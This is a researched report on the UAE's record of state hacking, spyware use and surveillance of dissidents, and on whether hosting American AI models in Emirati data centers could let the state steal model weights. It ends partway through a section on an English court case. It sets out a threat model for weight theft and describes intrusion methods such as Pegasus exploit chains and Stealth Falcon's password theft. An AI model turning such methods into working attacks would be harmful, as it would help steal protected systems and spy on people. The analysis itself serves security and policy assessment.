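# The UAE's hacking and surveillance record and the security of AI models hosted there

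## The Emirati state, its AI companies and what it means to host a model

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a federation of seven hereditary monarchies on the Persian Gulf. Abu Dhabi is the largest and holds most of the oil, and its ruler, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is president of the federation. Since the early 2010s, former operatives, American prosecutors and laboratories that examine phones have tied the Emirati state to the hacking of dissidents, journalists and foreign officials. More recently, the country has begun hosting American AI models. Microsoft uses chips in its Emirati data centers to provide access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, is funding Stargate UAE, a much larger site that OpenAI will help to operate. Whether hosting gives the Emirati government a way to take the models depends as much on the machines as on the government.

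### What a data center holds

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is stored as a very long list of numbers, which developers call model weights. During training, a computer repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text and slightly adjusts the weights in the direction that would have improved the prediction, until they encode nearly everything the model can do. To answer a question, software turns the words into numbers, multiplies them through the weights layer by layer, picks a likely next fragment, and repeats the process for each later fragment. The software is fairly ordinary. Most of the expense lies in the weights, and anyone with a usable copy can run the model without its developer. A trillion weights at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

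A developer cannot recall a stolen copy of a model's weights. It may never notice the theft, because the original stays in place, and the copy can run on any large enough set of chips without connecting to the developer's servers. OpenAI can close the account of a customer who misuses ChatGPT, but it has no such control over someone who holds the weights. The holder can also train away the refusals the developer built in, because they are stored in the same weights. A stolen copy does fall behind as the developer builds better models. It also needs hardware, but that is a weak obstacle in a country whose own companies run large data centers.

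Some developers give their model weights away. The Technology Innovation Institute, which the Abu Dhabi government funds, offers its Falcon models for free (Liloia, 2025, *How the UAE Is Betting Big on AI*). OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models private, which makes those weights worth stealing.

How much of a model is present at a site depends on what the site does. A person in Dubai can use a model running in Virginia without any of the model being in Dubai, because only text crosses the border. Storing a model puts a file on a disk at the site, but the owner can encrypt the file and keep the key in another country, so that a thief who took the disk couldn't read it.

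Inference means running a trained model to produce answers. Unlike storage, it requires the weights to be loaded in a machine's memory and, at some point, to be in a form the processor can do arithmetic with. A terabyte of weights is too much for one chip, so the operator spreads them over several, and a busy service loads many copies of the model on separate groups of chips. If Microsoft runs inference for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on its chips in the UAE, those weights are in machines in the country while it does so, wherever Microsoft keeps the stored files.

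Training a model at a site puts more of the developer's assets there than any other use of the site. The weights are there throughout, along with the snapshots that engineers save in case of a crash, the training data, and the code that implements the developer's methods. A competent team that obtained all of this could run the model and learn how to build the next one.

*OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the two companies were preparing a version for the Emirati government that would be fluent in the local dialect and might restrict content. One person who had worked on it told Albergotti that the UAE hoped it would follow the monarchy's political line. OpenAI makes such versions by fine-tuning, a short extra round of training that adjusts a finished model. It can do that work in the United States and serve the result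 from anywhere, so a custom ChatGPT for the Emirati government is not evidence that the government has the model's weights.

The host state is the government on whose territory a data center stands. Even if it owns nothing inside, its police can enter the building and its courts can give orders to the operator's local staff. Its officials also decide who gets a residence permit or a power connection. Every host state has these powers in some form. The UAE government has a further means of access, because people close to the top of the state run the companies that own many of the country's data centers.

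### Who owns and who chairs

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the president's brother, has a central role in much of the Emirati side. He became national security adviser by federal decree in 2016 and deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi in 2023, according to Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?*. The profile retells a Wall Street Journal investigation and is careless in places (it puts Donald Trump's second inauguration a year late).

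Tahnoon's current offices are better sourced. On 6 October 2026 he chaired a meeting of the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, which sets Abu Dhabi's policy on AI research and investment. *In presence of Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed, Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, lists Peng Xiao, the chief executive of G42, as a council member. The National's *Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council meets* (2026) identifies Tahnoon as both council chairman and National Security Adviser, so he still held the security post this month.

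Nobody disputes that Tahnoon also chairs G42. In *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting*, the Abu Dhabi Media Office, which is the government's press office, reported on a year-end board meeting he led. Two of the directors it named hold senior state positions. Khaldoon Al Mubarak runs Mubadala, a state investment fund, and Jassem Al Zaabi chairs the emirate's Department of Finance. Brad Smith of Microsoft and Egon Durban of the private equity firm Silver Lake represent American investors. The other directors named are Xiao and Martin Edelman.

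Who owns G42 is harder to establish. Three minority holders are on record:

- Mubadala took its stake by handing over two of its own companies, Injazat and the data center operator Khazna, as Khan, in *UAE's Mubadala takes stake in Abu Dhabi AI firm Group 42*, reported.
- Silver Lake invested $800 million in 2021, by the account in Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42*.
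- Microsoft (2024) announced that it would pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake and that Smith would join the board.

That leaves the majority of G42's shares to account for. G42 is a private company and rarely discloses figures about its equity. Its subsidiary Presight, which sells data analysis, trades on the Abu Dhabi stock exchange and has to publish accounts. The note on legal status in Presight's *Review report and condensed consolidated interim financial information* (2026) identifies the parent and controlling party as Group 42 Holding Ltd, a private company registered in Abu Dhabi's financial free zone, but does not say who owns that company.

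Tahnoon's chairmanship of G42 is documented, but there are only reports about his ownership. He may well own most of the company, directly or through Royal Group, a conglomerate he also chairs. According to Middle East AI News, G42 began in 2018 under Royal Group. The Decoder says he controls G42 but cites no shareholding. Microsoft calls it "the UAE's sovereign AI company", which describes its role but gives little information about who owns its shares.

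For the security of a data center I doubt the gap matters much.

 A national security adviser who chairs a company does not need 51% of the shares to have a request taken seriously by its managers.

Ownership of the companies under G42 is clearer. Core42 is its cloud-computing subsidiary. Khazna builds and runs data centers, and Khazna (2025) lists G42 as majority shareholder, with Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX holding minority stakes. MEED's *Khazna confirms MGX and Silver Lake as shareholders* reports that the telecommunications group e& owned 40% until it agreed to sell for $2.2 billion. Presight also has commercial ties to the state. Its accounts show that about 47% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from related parties, which include the Government of Abu Dhabi and sister companies, down from about 87% a year earlier.

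MGX invests in AI companies and infrastructure. Mubadala and G42 launched it in March 2024 with money from the Abu Dhabi government and Tahnoon as chairman, according to Caproasia. It has bought shares in OpenAI, most recently in an October 2025 sale that valued the company at $500 billion, according to Albergotti. These shares give MGX a financial claim on OpenAI but not a copy of its weights.

Lists of Tahnoon's chairmanships quickly go out of date. He was still chairing the state fund ADQ on 19 December 2025, according to ADQ (2025). Six weeks later, Abu Dhabi was moving ADQ's $263 billion into L'imad, a new fund under the crown prince, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi rolls $263B sovereign wealth fund ADQ into new investment vehicle* (2026). Tahnoon still has a say over the money. The Circuit's *Abu Dhabi assesses plans for sovereign funds in turbulent year* reports that he is leading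 a 2026 review of the emirate's main state investors, including L'imad.

### Capability, intent and opportunity

Whether the UAE could take a model's weights, whether it would want to, and what access hosting gives it are separate questions, and evidence that settles one may not settle the others.

A state's hacking capability depends on people, tools and money. Buying spyware (software that secretly copies data from a phone or computer and can switch on its microphone or camera) shows that a government can pay and has targets in mind, but not that its own engineers could break into a guarded server. Hiring foreign intelligence veterans to run operations, as the Emirati company DarkMatter did, is better evidence of skill. But a team that is very good at hacking phones may never have faced a cloud provider's security staff.

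Intent is what the state would choose to do with its hacking skill. A government risks little by hacking a dissident who has no powerful friends. Stealing from OpenAI or Microsoft would put at risk the UAE's supply of chips, investment and a growing military relationship with the United States. The National reports that in July 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a joint task force in Abu Dhabi on AI for military use. But a country that depends on a foreign supplier for its most important software has an obvious reason to want a copy that nobody can switch off. The UAE's record of hacking phones does not show which of these considerations matters more to its government.

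Hosting a model gives a state more opportunity to get at its weights. A distant government has to break in over the network or recruit an insider, while the host state can also physically enter the data center. Norway would gain much the same physical access to a data center in Norway, whatever its hacking record. The Emirati record bears on whether the state has the skill to use that access and how much restraint to expect from it.

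What a security review can establish also depends on whom it suspects. Outlook India, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that a CIA operative examined G42 and then advised Tahnoon on what it had to change to win American trust. G42 removed Chinese technology from its systems, and a senior US export-control official toured its headquarters and came away satisfied. If that account is right, the review mainly examined whether American technology could leak through G42 to China, which would not settle what the Emirati state might do on its own behalf.

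### The kinds of evidence

Former operatives can describe things outsiders don't see, such as who gave an order and why someone was targeted. But they have a reason to defend their own conduct, and in a compartmented operation each of them saw only a part. Prosecutors can compel documents, so their filings don't rely on memory alone. When a case ends in a settlement, however, the published facts are those both sides accepted, no witness is cross-examined, and the government has reasons to omit anything that would embarrass an ally or expose a source.

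Device forensics comes closest to physical evidence. An examiner copies a phone's logs and files and searches them for traces of known spyware, such as a process name or server address. A good match shows that someone attacked the phone with a particular product at about a particular time, but it is seldom enough to identify the customer. Linking a hacking operation to its operator is called attribution, and careful examiners state how confident they are in it. Laboratories mostly see the phones of people who already suspect something and know whom to ask, so their sample is skewed and provides little evidence of how many phones were hacked in total.

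Court findings are unusually strong evidence on the points they cover, because the opposing side has had the chance to challenge them, but they often cover few points. A judge may dismiss a claim because the court lacks jurisdiction or a foreign state has immunity, without deciding whether the hacking happened. Civil courts also generally require only that a claim be more likely true than not.

Corporate records and official announcements reliably show who chairs a board and who holds a declared stake. But the companies and governments that write them choose what to include, and no filing lists the requests a national security adviser makes of a company he chairs.

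Threat analysis differs from all of these because it doesn't require observing the UAE. An analyst supposes an attacker with a given budget, skill and degree of access, and works out which defenses would stop them. The result is a judgment about what is possible, and it can be badly wrong if the analyst misjudges the defenses, whose details the operators mostly keep secret. Much of the argument about weights still has to rely on threat analysis, because the hacking record is mainly about phones, computers and online accounts.

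## What former operatives and US prosecutors say about Project Raven

Project Raven was an Emirati hacking operation that employed former American intelligence staff. This section leaves out what the operatives and prosecutors said because the search service used for research blocked a search on the project, so there are no sources for their accounts. The earlier remark that DarkMatter hired foreign intelligence veterans is unsourced for the same reason. American law on this kind of work is public, though, and it shows how easily a foreign government can still hire former intelligence staff.

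### Leaving American intelligence for a foreign employer

In 2014 Congress began requiring some former intelligence staff to report jobs with foreign governments. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Former Intelligence Employees Must Report Foreign Jobs*, the requirement covered people with clearances for material derived from intelligence sources or methods, and it applied for up to two years after they left. It did not bar them from taking such jobs.

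Congress rewrote the law in 2022. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* now bars people who leave certain sensitive posts from doing national security, intelligence, military or internal security work for any foreign government for 30 months. The ban is permanent for China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Cuba and Syria. The UAE is not on that list, so this law allows a former American intelligence officer to work for an Emirati spy agency after 30 months.

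The ban also covers work for any company that a foreign government supervises, directs, controls or largely finances. It includes indirect employment and advice as well as salaried jobs. It applies to a US intelligence agency's own staff and to contractors and soldiers assigned to the agency.

Because the UAE's national security adviser chairs G42, an American agency could reasonably argue that the state directs the company. Even then, the work would have to relate to security, intelligence or the military. Running cloud services for a bank probably wouldn't count, while building a surveillance system for the police probably would.

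The head of each intelligence agency decides which posts are sensitive enough for the ban to apply. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies, set out the factors to consider in a March 2023 directive, *Requirements for Certain Employment Activities by Former Intelligence Community Employees*. They include whether a post requires a Top Secret clearance, whether it gives access to specially restricted programs, and how long that access lasts. Because these factors concern access to secrets, a talented hacker who had little such access could fall outside the ban.

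A larger gap is that the 30-month ban applies only to people who held a covered post on or after 15 March 2022, so it does not cover anyone who left American intelligence before then. Even for those it covers, knowledge of current American operations becomes outdated in 30 months, but skill at planning an intrusion or training a team lasts much longer, and a government building its own hacking service most needs to buy that skill.

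### Waivers and reporting

An agency can also waive the ban. The 2023 directive allowed a waiver of the 30-month wait only if it was found necessary to advance American national security. Congress relaxed the test in December 2024, and the head of the agency now has to find only that the waiver "will not harm" national security. The same test applies to the permanent ban. The Department of Energy's *Reporting Requirements for Former DOE-IN Employees* already uses the looser wording for the department's intelligence office.

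Under the old test, an applicant had to show that the job would help the United States, which is hard to do for most private work. An agency that regards the Emirati government as friendly could more easily conclude that a job there would do no harm. A waiver lasts up to five years and can be renewed, but time under a waiver doesn't count toward the 30-month ban.

The law requires former staff to report covered jobs when they accept them and every year afterwards, with no end date. Someone who knowingly breaks the ban or fails to report can go to prison for up to five years. The Director of National Intelligence must tell Congress each year how many former employees hold such jobs, who employs them, which foreign government they serve and what they do. The director must also certify that the agencies have no credible information that these people have broken federal law, violated Americans'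 privacy or taken part in human rights abuses.

The reports should give Congress a fair picture of who has gone to work for the UAE under these rules. The public may see much less, because the director can put details in a classified annex. The system also depends heavily on self-reporting, which is least reliable for people with the most to hide.

Military veterans face a separate restriction on working for some foreign governments, under the U.S. Code's *Prohibition on former members of the armed forces accepting post-service employment*.

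### Export controls on expertise

Export law can also control this work, because the State Department requires Americans to get authorization before they provide a "defense service" to foreigners. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 120.32 Defense service* defines this as helping with a defense article (a weapon or other item on the US Munitions List), supplying controlled technical data, or giving military training. The definition fits maintaining a missile better than telling a foreign spy agency whom to watch.

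In July 2024 the Department of State proposed to close that gap. Its *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024) proposal would require authorization for paid help with a foreign government's intelligence activities even if no defense article is involved. The rule would cover planning, leading and taking part in operations, analyzing what they collect, and training others to do any of this. It would also cover help to a government's "proxy or agent," so a state could not avoid the rule by working through a company. Payment would include gifts, lodging and political favors as well as cash.

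The proposed change to the definition had not taken effect by 8 June 2026. An American who helps a foreign service use a hacking tool that counts as a defense article already needs authorization, but one who offers only advice or analysis can more plausibly argue that the rules don't apply.

The Commerce Department proposed a companion rule. In 2018 Congress gave the department authority over Americans' work for foreign military intelligence services, and in December 2022 it extended that authority to foreign military, security and intelligence services generally, through an amendment written by Senator Ron Wyden. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Restrictions on U.S. Persons' Support for Foreign Military, Intelligence* (2024), Congress wanted to stop Americans from assisting services that threaten international peace or "spy on dissidents, journalists,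 and American citizens". The bureau, which runs Commerce's export controls, said its proposals would help prevent "hack-for-hire" businesses from getting around existing controls on intrusion tools.

The companion rule would require Americans to get a license to support the intelligence agencies of more than 40 countries, including civilian agencies. It would apply to Americans wherever they live, including in Abu Dhabi. The rule would select countries using the department's existing export-control groups (Federal Register, 2024), so its effect on work for Emirati intelligence would depend on which of those groups the UAE is in. The proposal was still on the bureau's regulatory agenda in September 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025).

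Neither proposal is aimed at the ordinary running of a data center. The State Department would exempt general information technology services, and its explanation mentions servers, basic network security and remote data centers. The exemption is sensible, because without it an American who replaced a failed server for an Emirati ministry might need the same permission as one who planned a hacking operation. But the proposals would therefore do little to screen the Americans who work around the machines that run AI models.

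These rules all apply to people with a tie to the United States. An Emirati engineer trained by an American can keep using what he learned after the American leaves, and the UAE can recruit intelligence veterans from other countries, whose governments may not impose such limits.

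## What phone forensics show about Gulf governments' use of spyware

Governments that lack the people to write hacking tools can buy them from companies such as NSO Group, an Israeli firm that sells governments spyware called Pegasus. *The Great iPwn* (2020), a report by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, found that Pegasus customers had hacked 36 phones at Al Jazeera, the broadcaster based in Qatar, and linked 15 of those phones to the UAE with medium confidence. The attribution is probably right, but the hacks are little evidence of the skill of the UAE's own hackers, because NSO supplied the difficult parts. Stealth Falcon, a group that builds its own tools and breaks into office computers, is a better guide to that skill, though the evidence that it works for the UAE is circumstantial.

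### How Pegasus gets into a phone

A 2013 description of Pegasus, apparently written by NSO, leaked with the emails of a rival company, Hacking Team. According to Citizen Lab's *The Million Dollar Dissident* (2016), the document describes two ways customers could attack a phone. In a one-click attack, the target has to tap a link in a text message. In a zero-click attack, the phone opens the malicious content by itself.

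Either way, the phone contacts a web server that hides the customer's location and forwards the request to an installation server on the customer's premises. That server checks the phone's model and sends back an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw in the phone's software to take control of it. If the attack fails, the phone goes on to a harmless website so that its owner suspects nothing. If it works, Pegasus can copy messages, contacts and passwords and record calls. It sends what it collects through a chain of relay servers to hide which government is spying.

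The exploit is the expensive part. The best exploits use zero-days, flaws the manufacturer doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. In November 2015 the broker Zerodium paid $1 million for a set of iPhone exploits similar to the one NSO's customer used the following year.

### Finding an infection

Investigators used to be able to detect Pegasus through text messages, because a target could search old messages for a strange link and send it to them. Zero-click attacks leave no such message, so investigators have had to examine the phone's internet traffic and internal records.

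Tamer Almisshal, an investigative journalist at Al Jazeera, worried that someone was hacking his phone. In January 2020 he let Citizen Lab record which servers the phone contacted and how much data it exchanged with them. On 19 July it contacted a server that the lab had already identified, by scanning the internet, as one that installs Pegasus. In the 54 minutes before that, it made 228 connections to parts of Apple's iCloud service that it contacted only 30 times in the rest of more than 3,000 hours of monitoring. The 228 connections ended just before the installation began, so the lab concluded that the attack had come through Apple's servers.

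Sixteen seconds after its last contact with the installation server, the phone began sending data to three servers it had never contacted before. It sent them about 270 megabytes over the next 16 hours and then stopped. None of these observations would prove much alone, but the whole sequence is hard to explain innocently.

The lab also obtained records from another Al Jazeera phone while Pegasus was still running on it. The records showed an unfamiliar program with full control of the phone, running from a folder that Apple's software seems to use for updates. The program was communicating with servers the lab had linked to the UAE. The records traced its launch to a built-in Apple process that handles iMessage and FaceTime, which suggested how the attackers had got in. The lab couldn't extract the program to read its code, so it identified the spyware by its name, location and connections.

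Failed steps in an attack can leave traces too. Citizen Lab's *From Pearl to Pegasus* (2021) found that a zero-click exploit repeatedly crashed the part of iMessage that prepares image previews, and the phone logged each crash. Amnesty International's technical team independently saw the same attacks around the same time, and the two groups confirmed that their observations matched.

Outsiders can't repeat all of this work. *Pearl 2 Pegasus* (2022), Citizen Lab's report on three more victims in Bahrain, withholds the names of the programs found in most of the infections, presumably so that NSO wouldn't change them. But Apple separately warned two of the three victims that government attackers had targeted them. In another investigation, Front Line Defenders found Pegasus on the phones of six Palestinian human rights defenders, and both Citizen Lab and Amnesty confirmed the result. These checks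 are good reason to trust the labs when they identify Pegasus, but they don't help much with identifying the customer, which is harder.

### From a server to a government

Citizen Lab found NSO's servers by accident while tracking Stealth Falcon. It came across fake copies of a website critical of Arab governments. Each copy contained a nearly invisible frame that loaded a page from an unrelated address, whose server redirected visitors to Google in an unusual way. The lab scanned the internet for other servers that redirected visitors in the same way and found 237.

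To find out whose they were, the lab looked through old scans of the internet. At least 19 of the 237 had once redirected visitors to Google in a different but equally distinctive way. A search for that older fingerprint turned up 83 addresses from 2013 and 2014, two of which matched web domains registered to NSO Group. The lab later obtained the spyware and found hundreds of labels containing the word "Pegasus" in its files.

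That identifies the seller. To tell the customers apart, Citizen Lab grouped servers that seemed to belong to the same system. Its report *The Kingdom Came to Canada* (2018) linked 1,091 servers to 36 operators. The lab gave each operator a code name and then looked for the phones it was monitoring.

Internet providers keep a temporary record of the web addresses their customers have recently looked up. Phones infected with Pegasus regularly contacted the spyware's servers for instructions, so the lab queried providers to see whether their records included those servers' addresses. It found likely infections on the networks of 120 providers in 45 countries. The method shows that a phone on a certain network has probably contacted a certain operator's servers, but not whose phone it is.

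The last step relies on motive. If an operator spies almost entirely inside one country, and its known targets are people that country's government has harassed before, the operator probably works for that government. The inference is weaker when two allied governments dislike the same people, as Gulf rulers often do. One government might also hack someone as a favor to another.

A lab may therefore be highly confident that Pegasus was on a phone, moderately confident about which government put it there, and unable to determine what data the spyware took.

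### The cases that concern the UAE

Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human rights activist, received two text messages on 10 and 11 August 2016 promising "new secrets" about torture in Emirati prisons. He didn't tap the links but sent them to Citizen Lab, where researchers recognized the web address. They opened a link on a factory-reset iPhone running the same version of Apple's software as his. A blank page appeared, the browser closed after about ten seconds, and spyware installed itself. The researchers and the security company Lookout found that the spyware had used three previously unknown flaws, which Apple fixed about ten days after the lab first reported them.

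The researchers had captured the attack as it ran, so they could be sure what it would have done to Mansoor's phone. They were less sure who had sent it, but Citizen Lab called the Emirati government the likely operator because NSO sells only to governments, the exploits were very expensive, and the UAE had targeted Mansoor before.

In July 2012, a booby-trapped Word document infected Mansoor's laptop with Hacking Team's spyware. The spyware sent data to an Emirati intelligence agency that, according to Citizen Lab, apparently operated under the auspices of Sheikh Tahnoon's office. Tahnoon now chairs G42, the country's main AI company. This connects him to a hacking operation, but Citizen Lab's finding is tentative, the attack took place six years before G42 was founded, and the finding does not show that Tahnoon ordered or knew of the attack.

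The Al Jazeera case is larger. In June 2017 the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Bahrain and Egypt cut ties with Qatar, and they later demanded that it shut the channel down. In July and August 2020 Pegasus customers hacked the personal phones of 36 of its journalists, producers, anchors and executives. Citizen Lab divided the phones among four operators:

- One that it attributed to the UAE with medium confidence spied on 15 phones.
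- One that it attributed to Saudi Arabia with medium confidence spied on 18, including one of the same 15.
- Two that it couldn't identify spied on one phone and three phones.

The lab gave two reasons for naming the UAE. The operator seemed to spy mainly on people inside the country, and it had hacked someone who had earlier received Pegasus links using the same web domain as the links sent to Mansoor. The second reason depends on the Mansoor attribution, which was itself only "likely," and the lab kept the hacked person's identity secret. If someone other than the UAE sent Mansoor the links, only the first reason remains. But it is difficult to see who else would spend so much effort spying there, so medium confidence seems about right.

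The lab also considered whether the Saudi-linked operator might be Emirati, since the UAE has targeted Saudi activists and the two operators had appeared together before. It thought this less likely because the operators shared only one known target and no servers, and each worked mainly in a different country. If the lab was wrong, the UAE hacked more Al Jazeera targets than the 15 attributed to it.

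Rania Dridi, a presenter at the London-based channel Al Araby, was another victim. Her phone's records showed at least six infections between October 2019 and July 2020, at least two of which probably used zero-days. Her phone sent data to the UAE-linked operator's servers in July 2020. The lab had no traffic records for the 2019 infections, so it could identify the operator only for the later ones.

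### Saudi Arabia and Bahrain

The clearest step-by-step account of a zero-click attack comes from Almisshal's phone, which sent its data to the Saudi-linked operator. His case is therefore evidence about Saudi Arabia's use of spyware rather than the UAE's, although reports on the Al Jazeera hacking often mention the two governments together.

In 2018, Citizen Lab traced a suspected spyware infection to Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident with asylum in Canada, without evidence of infection from the phone itself. The lab had noticed what looked like one infected phone in Quebec moving between a home internet provider and a university network on summer evenings. It had already linked the spyware's operator to Saudi Arabia. Researchers looked among Saudis in Quebec for someone with a matching routine and found Abdulaziz, who had an evening activity on campus. His movements on two specific days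 matched the phone's.

A match on two evenings would be weak evidence on its own, especially since the researchers had been looking for one. But they then found a fake parcel notice on his phone with a link to a known Pegasus domain. It had arrived the same day he ordered something from Amazon, and he remembered thinking it was about his order. The lab couldn't prove that he had tapped the link, but it concluded with high confidence that his phone was infected, because any other victim would have needed to have the same routine and be of interest to the Saudi government.

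Citizen Lab examined phone logs sent in by Bahraini activists and found that nine people's phones had been infected with spyware. It dated six of the hacks to between June 2020 and February 2021, but could establish only a latest possible month for the other three. It attributed four of the nine cases to Bahrain's government with high confidence, because the operator appeared to spy only in Bahrain and Qatar. One of the four people had discussed an earlier hacking attempt in an interview, and the operator hacked their phone about six hours after the interview first aired.

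The lab had not established who hacked the other five. One of them, Moosa Abd-Ali, lives in London, and the lab had never seen Bahrain use Pegasus successfully outside Bahrain and Qatar. It therefore suspected that another government had hacked him, perhaps on Bahrain's behalf. It did not name that government, so the case is not evidence against the UAE.

The three further victims were a lawyer, a psychiatrist and a journalist, whose phones were infected between June and September 2021. Citizen Lab expressed high confidence only that the spyware was Pegasus, and did not trace the three infections to a particular operator. It blamed Bahrain because of the victims' history with the government and Bahrain's earlier use of Pegasus. That is a reasonable guess, but the lab had stronger evidence in the case of the four activists.

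Bahrain is much smaller and poorer than the UAE, yet it used the same zero-click attacks in the same year, so owning Pegasus does not show that a government is a leading hacking power.

### NSO's promise to stop abuse

Citizen Lab published its findings on the nine Bahraini activists on 24 August 2021. Pegasus infected the phone of the lawyer, Mohammed Al-Tajer, on about 2 September, and again around the 15th and the 27th. NSO's response to such findings, that when it suspects misuse by a customer "NSO investigates, NSO alerts, NSO terminates," as Citizen Lab quotes it, is hard to accept given this timing.

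NSO could reasonably reply that a week is too short for an investigation and that a different customer may have hacked Al-Tajer, but the UAE's record is harder to explain that way. Citizen Lab exposed the attack on Mansoor in August 2016. If its attributions are right, the UAE was still using Pegasus nearly four years later, with newer and better exploits, to spy on 15 phones at Al Jazeera. In that case, NSO had either never cut the UAE off or had taken it back as a customer.

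Spyware companies also say their products are for catching terrorists and criminals, as Citizen Lab notes of NSO and three of its competitors. That promise offers critics little protection where insulting the country's leaders is a crime. Emirati authorities jailed Mansoor on that charge in 2011, so an Emirati customer could call him a criminal under the country's own law.

### Stealth Falcon

From 2012 to 2016, a group Citizen Lab named Stealth Falcon attacked the computers of Emirati dissidents and journalists. It sent links that passed through a fake link-shortening service, which profiled the target's computer and checked which antivirus programs it had. It also sent Word documents that installed custom spyware if the reader enabled macros, small programs embedded in the document. Citizen Lab judged these methods, which relied mostly on persuading people to click, much less sophisticated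 than the Pegasus attack on Mansoor.

The group is suspected of having an Emirati sponsor because it targeted people the Emirati state also pursued. *Citizen Lab researchers uncover extensive Twitter cyber espionage campaign* (University of Toronto) reports that 73% of the more than 400 pieces of bait researchers collected concerned the UAE. Five of the targets were later arrested or convicted in their absence. In *A Stealth Falcon Quietly Snatches Its Twitter Prey*, Deibert (2016) wrote that his lab had no "smoking gun" but thought the circumstantial evidence strongly suggested the UAE.

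Stealth Falcon may also be linked to Project Raven. According to the security company ESET Research, Reuters reported in 2019 that Raven went after the same kinds of targets as Stealth Falcon. Amnesty concluded from this overlap that the two were the same group. If so, some of the group's early skill came from Americans, and the later attacks suggest that it could still hack after the program was exposed.

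By 2023 the group's tools had improved a great deal. ESET found a program it named Deadglyph on the computers of a Middle Eastern government body and attributed it to Stealth Falcon with high confidence. Deadglyph encrypted its main components with a key derived from the infected machine, so a copy moved to another computer wouldn't run properly. It fetched most of its functions as modules from the attackers' server only when needed, which limited what an investigator could recover. ESET estimated there were nine to fourteen modules and obtained three. One had retrieved the victim's Outlook mail file. The copy ESET examined would remove itself if it lost contact with the server for more than an hour.

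*CVE-2025-33053, Stealth Falcon and Horus* (Check Point Research, 2025) describes how Stealth Falcon tried to break into a Turkish defense company in March 2025. The group used a file that looked like a PDF report on a damaged telescopic mast. Opening the file started a genuine Windows diagnostic program but set its working folder to one on the attackers' server. The program starts other Windows tools by name and looks in its working folder first, so it ran the attackers' software instead of the real tool. Microsoft fixed this zero-day flaw on 10 June 2025.

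The attackers' software first checked for products from 17 security companies, then loaded a small program that collected details about the computer so the operators could decide whether the victim was worth more valuable tools. Check Point concluded that the group had written this program from scratch, although it was built to work with Mythic, a free framework that security testers use to manage computers they have broken into. A cleanup step meant to shut down earlier stages of the attack mistakenly tried to stop programs called "i" and "e," which didn't exist.

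Of the other tools, the most relevant to a company network steals passwords from a domain controller, the server that checks logins for an organization's Windows computers. Windows normally locks the files that hold the passwords, so the tool reads them from a virtual copy of the disk. An attacker can then use the passwords to log in as other people across the organization. The tool only works after the attackers have taken control of the domain controller.

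Check Point attributed the 2025 attack to Stealth Falcon based on its code, servers, methods and choice of targets, but did not name a sponsoring government. Attributing the attack to the UAE therefore depends on two claims, that Stealth Falcon carried it out and that Stealth Falcon is Emirati, and the second is still the weaker. The group's recent targets include government and defense bodies in Turkey, Qatar, Egypt and Yemen, which fits Emirati interests but would also fit Saudi ones.

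### Bought tools and a state's own hackers

A Pegasus customer chooses whom to spy on and reads the results, but depends on NSO to find flaws and write new exploits. Citizen Lab reported that NSO also registered new servers for all its clients after researchers exposed the old ones in 2018. When a Bahraini activist updated to Apple's iOS 14 in September 2020, the operator had to go back to texting a link because the zero-click exploit apparently no longer worked.

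Customers can also be careless. In November 2019, Turkey's government computer-security team put web domains belonging to the UAE-linked and Saudi-linked operators on a public list of malicious addresses. Citizen Lab saw both operators still using two of the listed domains in August 2020. A well-run intelligence service would normally have abandoned the domains, regardless of whether NSO or its customers failed to notice the listing.

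Stealth Falcon's operators had to do more of the work themselves than buyers of commercial spyware do. They adapted their tools to particular defenses and kept improving them over several years, which takes a standing team. But they may have bought some tools too. Citizen Lab found signs that the group was also using Pegasus, and Check Point describes it as acquiring zero-days, which may mean that it bought them. Reuters reported that DarkMatter bought the phone exploit Karma for the Emirati government.

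None of this shows an ability to steal from a guarded data center. A phone's owner usually has no security staff, and an exploit that works on one iPhone will work on millions of others. A large cloud provider monitors its systems, restricts what each employee can reach, and can change its defenses without telling anyone. Stealth Falcon's attacks on office networks are closer to what such a theft would require, because they involve taking over one computer and then collecting passwords for others. But its known targets are regional government and defense bodies, which may be much easier to break into than Microsoft.

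Phone hacking could still matter indirectly, because an engineer's phone may hold passwords, login codes and private information useful for blackmail. No data-center worker appears among the victims described here, but that is weak evidence that the UAE does not target them. An engineer at an American cloud company who suspected an attack would more likely go to the company's security team than to a public-interest laboratory, and that team might not tell anyone else.

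## What courts and technology companies concluded

The firmest public finding against a member of the Emirati leadership came from an English family court, which concluded that the ruler of Dubai had probably authorized Pegasus attacks on six phones. The judge accepted the evidence of a Citizen Lab researcher whom opposing lawyers had questioned for more than six hours in April 2021. Citizen Lab can publish its attributions without such questioning. An American court has yet to decide whether DarkMatter hacked a Saudi activist. The WhatsApp case concerns an Israeli company, and the Twitter case concerns the Saudi government. Mozilla, Apple and Google took action against Emirati products without claiming to have proof of spying.

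### The ruler of Dubai's family dispute

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum rules Dubai and is the UAE's prime minister. His former wife, Princess Haya of Jordan, left Dubai for England in April 2019, and the two went to court there over their children. During the case she accused him of having her phone hacked, along with the phones of two of her lawyers, her personal assistant and two of her security staff.

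In *Re Al M (Fact-finding)*, McFarlane (2021) had to decide whether anyone had attacked the phones with Pegasus and, if so, whether they had acted for the sheikh. The princess had to prove both points on the balance of probabilities, the usual civil standard. This meant the evidence had to show that the sheikh was probably responsible, not just that he was the most likely of several suspects.

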